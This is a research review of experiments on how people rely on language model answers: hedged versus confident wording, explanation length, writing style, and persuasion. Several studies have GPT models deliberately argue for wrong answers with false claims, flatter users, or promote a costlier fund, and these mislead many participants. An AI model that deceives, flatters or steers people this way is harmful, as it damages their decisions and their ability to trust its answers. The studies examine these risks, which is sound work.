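It isn't clear that language models write text that is easy to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that articles by models were more complex, harder to read and slightly less certain in tone than articles by people. Readability scores usually reflect the length of words and sentences, so a text can score as difficult and still contain no clumsy phrases. Arguments about language models often confuse text that is fluent in the everyday sense with text that is easy to process.

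### Adding doubt to a search engine's answers

The largest of these experiments is in Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). In September 2023, the researchers asked 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people would know the answer to. Participants could use any resources they liked. Some also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

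One group saw the original answers. For two other groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt instead of "Yes" or "No". One of these groups saw it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like"), and the other saw an impersonal version ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer, including its links, stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers received the doubtful opening, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong.

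| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

Doubt expressed in the first person significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, while impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right and the questions it got wrong.

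| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83% | 48% |

In both groups, opening the AI's answer with an expression of doubt raised people's accuracy when the AI was wrong by more than it lowered their accuracy when the AI was right. If people had rejected some of the doubtful answers at random, they would have lost more than they gained, because they already agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones. So some of them seem to have found out which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, the share who said they had based their answer on their own internet search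 rose from 23% to 34% when the AI's answer opened with doubt. These results support the effort and attention accounts. Showing the aid's confidence did not reduce errors in the simulated ship task, but the students there had nowhere to look for more evidence.

The two phrasings may also have worked differently. Only the first-person group resisted wrong answers more than the control group even when those answers expressed no doubt (44% against 33%). The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, and more of them blamed the doubt on the system's own limits (21% against 7%). If first-person doubt lowers people's opinion of the whole system, that would support the authority account. But Kim and colleagues did not plan this breakdown, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two phrasings.

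On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw an answer that expressed doubt were still about 13 to 17 points less accurate than people who never saw the AI. Anchoring predicts that some loss of accuracy would remain. So does effort, since people could still stop early by accepting the AI's answer. But using the AI did not save time. People who had the AI's plain answers took 2.1 minutes a question, while people with no AI took 1.6 minutes. The people with no AI were also more accurate, and nearly all of them searched the internet.

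Click records give another reason to be cautious about self-reports. Participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it gave the same answer as the AI, and a person who does this could honestly say that they had checked.

### Confident, plain and doubtful phrases

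Kim's participants saw doubtful and ordinary answers, but no especially confident ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared all three in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked 25 people to imagine a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. For each of 106 questions about capital cities, people saw only the start of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

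People relied on answers with confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and about as often on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is". They relied on answers with doubtful openings about 10% of the time. People therefore seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one, so removing phrases like "I'm certain" from a model's answers would probably do little to reduce reliance.

This design isolates the effect of wording almost perfectly, because participants had no answer to judge. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about how people respond to wording when they also have the answer's content, their own knowledge and something to lose.

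Three further groups of 25 people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. For one group, Marvin's confidence always matched its accuracy. This group soon relied on nearly every confident answer and almost no doubtful ones, and chose well 97% of the time.

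Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on 73% of them, which the researchers describe as overreliance. But about two-thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on one gained about a third of a point on average, while looking it up gained nothing. Unless people could tell which answers were wrong, their best strategy was to rely on every confident answer. They relied on 81%, which was too few under these scoring rules.

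In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was reliable again, but this group chose well only 86% of the time, while a group that had been given five right answers in doubtful wording recovered to 98%. Unjustified confidence seems to do more lasting damage than unjustified doubt, though with 25 people in each group the size of the difference is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues also examined why models sounded so sure, testing nine models between June and November 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. Without special instructions, the models rarely expressed doubt. When prompts asked them to express a level of certainty or explain their reasoning, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. These results are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

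The cause may persist in later models. Developers train models partly with a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's preferences. One public reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the preference data behind it, people had also rejected doubtful text slightly more often than they chose it. Kim's participants were likewise less willing to use a system that expressed doubt in the first person, although that wording protected them best from errors.

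### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the confidence and length of answers together. Across six experiments, 301 people each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all now old models.

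The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but people got very little of it from the explanations.

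People also overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the multiple-choice questions. Part of this may be due to how the researchers selected the questions. They chose ones that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so the two models were right only 55% and 50% of the time. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have guessed too high.

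In three of the six experiments, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. Median lengths were 64 to 115 words for long explanations, 24 to 34 for short ones, and about nine for answers without an explanation. People gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer. They also gave higher estimates to short explanations than to none, and higher still to long ones, with evidence of about 25 to 1 for a difference between long and short. Yet long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

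This looks like evidence that when an answer comes with an argument, people feel less need to check it. But longer explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, and these results can't separate the effects of the two. The comparison between short explanations and none comes closest to isolating the effect of having any argument.

Changing how confident the answers sounded also changed what they said. In one question, a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 gave that answer, but when told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together. This gave readers a false reason for doubt as well as a doubtful tone. Kim's experiment is the better test of tone because it did not change the reasons.

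To estimate the effect of matching the models' tone to their calculated confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the two happened to match. People were then better at recognising which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

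### Writing style and source label

Experiments with fixed text can show the effect of a source label but not of the text itself. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) and *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) vary both independently. The two reports describe the same design with the same number of participants and seem to be analyses of a single experiment, so counting them as independent confirmation would be a mistake.

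Each of the 285 American participants read four stories about someone with a money problem, such as whether to buy travel insurance or how to pay off a credit card, with one piece of advice per story. ChatGPT had written the original advice in a neutral, analytical style. The researchers rewrote it by hand in the measured style of a financial planner and in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the figures and the recommendation the same. Some participants saw an accurate source label (AI, expert or online community), some saw a false one and some saw none.

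People rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, and they could tell the styles apart without labels. When people who saw no labels ranked all three versions of another piece of advice, 48% put the planner's style first, 32% the forum's and 21% the AI's. Only 7% of all participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

The researchers conclude that style had broader effects than labels. This is true of how clear and safe people thought the advice was, but the planner's style and an expert label had about the same effect on whether people would feel comfortable following it. The planner's style raised comfort by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the AI style, and an expert label raised it by 0.21 compared with no label. An AI label did not significantly change it.

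The reports disagree on whether the effect of style depends on the label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* finds that the two effects add up. The other report finds that false labels weakened some differences between the styles, but it reports this in only two of 40 possible cases (two kinds of labelling, two style comparisons and ten questions). Chance alone would produce about two, so it seems safer to conclude that the effects add up.

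The readability results are the most useful here. People found the AI style the hardest of the three to read and the forum style the easiest, about half a standard deviation better than the AI style. They were no readier to follow the forum's advice than the AI's, though they should have been if easy reading led directly to acceptance. They thought the forum writer knew less, which seems to have cancelled out the advantage in readability. Readability may still have helped the planner's style, which was easier to read than the AI style and sounded more knowledgeable.

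This evidence is indirect because each style combined tone, structure, reasoning and personal voice. The forum versions also sometimes contained extra details. The researchers rewrote two of the three styles by hand, so the AI style may have come last partly because nobody had reworked it.

The experiment measures what makes advice appealing rather than automation bias itself, because none of the advice was deliberately wrong and nobody had to act on it. Kapadia and colleagues found that trust was the strongest predictor of stated willingness to follow the advice, but people gave both ratings within the same few minutes, so a generous mood could have raised both.

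### Whether anyone has tested fluency alone

The experiments differ in how much they changed at once and in how close their measures came to a real decision.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What changed with it | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening phrase on some answers | A few extra words | Answered questions, with freedom to search |
| Zhou and colleagues, first game | Opening phrase | Nothing, since there was no answer | Said whether they would rely on it |
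| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated confidence and length | The reasons in the explanation | Estimated the chance that the answer was right |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Writing style and source label | Readability, tone, structure and some details | Rated and ranked advice |

The evidence is strongest for confident wording, because two experiments changed little else and one of them measured what people did when the advice was wrong. The effects of length and explanation are harder to separate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied explanations and clickable sources independently, in both right and wrong answers, which helps in part, but answers with explanations were still longer than those without. Separating the two effects would also require answers with filler that was as long as an explanation but gave no reasons.

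None of these experiments changed fluency alone, and such experiments seem to be rare for language model text. The nearest recent work, *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), measured processing fluency and degraded videos in several ways. People found videos with unclear speech more credible than videos with an unclear picture or with sound and picture out of sync. This result is hard to reconcile with a rule that anything difficult to take in seems less true, unless unclear speech was the easiest of these faults to deal with.

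Researchers could make a chatbot's sentences clumsy and see whether people accept fewer wrong answers, but bad grammar is a reasonable sign of a careless writer, so a fall in acceptance could come from what people inferred about the source. Faint print or an awkward font would avoid this problem because readers learn nothing from them about who wrote the text. These changes would be weaker than what most people have in mind when they worry about fluent machines, though, and the history of research on hard-to-read fonts suggests that a convincing test would need far more participants than the first studies used.

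## Experiments with people using language model assistants

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain, and it will usually give reasons. People may therefore follow wrong advice because those reasons persuaded them, which is a rival explanation to automation bias. A person who weighs a false argument against what they know and finds it convincing has made a mistake, but they haven't skipped the evidence, as people do in automation bias.

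Suppose a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and someone wants to know on which day it was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but many people think of day 5 first. If people accept "day 5" from a chatbot as often without an explanation as with one, they are probably not checking the answer. If they accept it more often with an explanation, the explanation has probably persuaded some of them, although a long explanation can also impress people who don't understand it.

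### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used the sourdough puzzle and 29 other questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered all 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, with false claims if necessary. They warned the students that the advisor might not always be correct and told them not to look anything up.

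In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students answered again and then saw the correct answer. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

Students switched to their adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because the students were so unsure, so even the adviser that was always wrong had some influence. Its students knew its record was poor, since they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Across all three groups, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

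The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record made no difference. Students switched 90% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

Repeated errors therefore reduced reliance only when someone pointed them out. The authority account predicts this if people start with a high opinion of the assistant and lower that opinion when they see it fail. The effort account predicts it too, because a known record of errors makes it more worthwhile to think a question through. Anchoring predicts that the record would matter little, so it can't be the main explanation. The responsibility account makes no clear prediction. In the Berlin simulation, too, students seemed to become more careful after an obvious failure.

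Students without feedback estimated that the adviser that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the others, yet they followed all three advisers about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer on one question but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

### The argument and the bare answer

The third experiment comes closest to separating persuasion from unchecked acceptance. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have conversations or see only one line stating "the correct answer". The adviser's record was either perfect or entirely wrong. This time, the last question was one that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students gave up their correct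 answer.

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, students switched 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a one-line answer, compared with about 3% expected by chance. After subtracting chance, the one-line answer had a little over a third of the effect of the conversation. Persuasion by argument can't explain that part of the effect, because the one-line answer contained no argument.

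Something in the conversation caused the rest of the effect, and the reasons given are the most likely candidate. But the instructions also described the one-line answer as a hint from "an experimental AI assistant", while students in conversations had "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some students less willing to follow the hint. A fairer comparison would use the same description for both.

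Other evidence also suggests that people responded to the content of the arguments. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. One-line answers showed no such difference (25% for true answers and 32% for false ones). Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave an advantage of about one percentage point when people were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People need to know something about a subject to recognise a bad argument. Some false answers were also hard to defend. GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of conversations when it had to argue for the wrong answer to the sourdough puzzle.

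*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also compared verdicts with and without explanations. Some participants saw only a statement that a headline or trivia item was true or false, while others also saw a reason. The deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

The effort account may still explain part of the persuasion. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed demanding thought were somewhat harder to persuade, while people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not. Finding the flaw in a dense argument takes effort, and participants earned nothing for being right. They were also not allowed to search for other evidence, so we can learn little from these experiments about whether people would check an assistant's claims against another source.

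### Human and machine persuaders

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues analysed the final decisions of 263 American adults recruited online, each of whom had talked to either another participant or GPT-5. Both kinds of adviser argued for assigned answers, and everyone got feedback. The researchers called both "an advisor" without saying which was which.

When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50% of the time. By the last conversation, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

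One possible reason is that people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, so they take its record more seriously. But the human advisers also argued less well. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, while GPT-5 used it in 59%. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements 35% of the time. Listeners who had just learned that a human adviser was right might still have had little confidence in that adviser's reasoning.

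This comparison therefore confounds the adviser's authority with the quality of the argument, as any comparison of real human and machine advisers will. Weak evidence suggests that the argument mattered more. About half of the people who had talked to a human thought they had talked to an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who guessed correctly. If believing that the adviser was a machine were enough to make people defer, they should have followed it more often. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and there were too few people to rule out a moderate effect.

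Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in each conversation. Language model advisers that flattered people were more successful, even when the flattery came in the opening message. That makes it less likely that the advisers were only flattering people who had already agreed, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it caused the agreement.

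### A chatbot that promotes a fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested advice from a source that, unlike Jones's advisers, might gain from it. In the online experiment at the University of Bayreuth, each investor decided how much of 100 units of income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose one of two providers. Both providers' funds tracked the same index, but Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

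Which provider is better depends only on the amount invested. Someone who invests 45 units a period keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, before growth, which is the same for both. Someone who invests 100 units keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. A is better below about 66.7 units and B is better above that, however the index moves.

Of 300 investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better of two providers. Other investors could talk to an adviser that promoted one of the providers, chosen at random. The chatbot was GPT-5 mini, which identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better provider.

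| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot described as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| A self-reported financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of good choices by nearly 24 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and cut it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one. Other participants changed investors' choices less in both directions, even though they earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. The professionals' effects were closer to the chatbot's. With only 200 investors in that group, the experiment can't show a clear difference between professionals and the chatbot when they promoted the worse provider.

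Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Knowing this made no significant difference. The result counts against the idea that people follow a chatbot because they think it is impartial, but the warning was weak, since investors didn't know how large the bonus was or which choice would trigger it.

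Participants could have checked the advice, because the fees were available and the calculation is short, but it was hardly worth the trouble. At the index's average growth, choosing the worse provider cost an investor less than 9p, while participants earned about 32p a minute. The effort account predicts that people will accept advice here, and doing so seems reasonable. Someone choosing a real pension fund would have far more reason to check.

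Greubel and colleagues also found that the chatbot misled people who would probably have chosen well alone. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, for whom B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted A. These investors may not have understood the problem, though, because 72% of those who put in less also chose B, even though A was better for them. Many people in both groups probably just picked the lower percentage fee, which was right only for those who invested more, and so had no good argument against the chatbot's recommendation.

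The transcripts suggest persuasion. Most investors sent only one message, and the chatbot mentioned the fees in 91% of conversations. Neither the types of argument nor the style of language explained why it did better than people. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was. The chatbot scored 6.2 out of 9 on average and human advisers 4.7, and allowing for this score reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2. (With measures of language style included as well, 6.3 points remained.)

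This is weak evidence about the cause, because GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice and may favour its own way of writing. Greubel and colleagues call the explanation tentative. Every recommendation came with reasons, so the experiment can't show how many people would have followed the chatbot without them. The researchers also tested the different types of adviser on different days, so investors weren't randomly assigned to them.

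### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people sometimes accept an AI's answer with almost no thought of their own, which they call cognitive surrender. They describe AI as a third system of thinking alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. They distinguish surrender, in which people stop deliberating altogether, from automation bias, which they see as a matter of specific errors. According to a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two.

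Their experiments used seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, much like the sourdough question. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first study, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory. People without the chatbot got 46% right. People with it got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people without the chatbot (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

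The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. If people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, wrong advice cut their accuracy from about 46% to about 19% and caused roughly a third of their errors.

Shaw and Nave recorded whether participants opened the chat and what they finally answered, which doesn't show whether they thought about the chatbot's answers. Someone who read the explanation, tried the sum and found the wrong answer convincing would leave the same record as someone who copied it. The results could therefore reflect either surrender or persuasion by a short, plausible explanation. Including a group that saw the chatbot's answer without the explanation would have helped separate the two, as would asking people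 immediately afterwards to explain the solution.

#### Time pressure

The second study gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people unlimited time. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Hurried people did not rely on the chatbot more, although the effort and attention accounts both predict that they would. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72% and 75%).

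One reason may be that typing a question to a chatbot and reading the reply also takes time. An aid that shows its answer immediately, as in a cockpit, might be a better test. Shaw and Nave also counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some people may have run out of time before they could submit the chatbot's answer.

#### Pay and feedback

In the third study, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group with neither pay nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they weren't simply becoming more suspicious of it.

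This result counts against the strongest version of the surrender account, because people could scrutinise the answers when they had a reason to. But we can't tell from it which account is right, because pay and feedback changed together. An effect of pay alone would favour the effort account, while an effect of feedback alone, like the effect of a warning about errors, would fit both the effort and authority accounts.

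Pay and feedback didn't clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice. They raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a puzzle without the chatbot, and from 31% to 46% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Accuracy was therefore about 12 points lower with wrong advice when people had no pay or feedback, and about 19 points lower when they had both, although the larger gap could be due to chance. People who got pay and feedback made fewer mistakes with the chatbot partly because they were trying harder in general.

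Across the studies, people who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. That fits the authority account, though participants rated their trust only after finishing the puzzles. Enjoyment of demanding thought was a less consistent predictor. In the first study, people who enjoyed it more used the chatbot less, but they were not reliably more likely to reject its wrong answers.

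### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Puzzles and invented funds matter little to participants. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with doctors, whose training gives them much more to check an answer against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

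Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
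| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The reasoning scores cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points. However, every doctor in the trial had GPT-4o, so this loss includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lack of the correct advice that helped the other group. Some doctors would also have missed these diagnoses without GPT-4o.

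The trial doesn't separate the five accounts either. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool) as possible mechanisms. These roughly match the responsibility, authority and effort accounts, but the researchers varied only whether the advice contained errors. Since every doctor had the training, the trial also can't show whether training helped, only that it didn't fully protect them.

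A doctor who followed a wrong recommendation may have accepted it to save time or been persuaded by a plausible case for the wrong disease. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* refers to a "fluency trap", but the trial didn't vary how the recommendations were written. The article also notes that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted GPT-4o. The averages therefore include doctors who never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.
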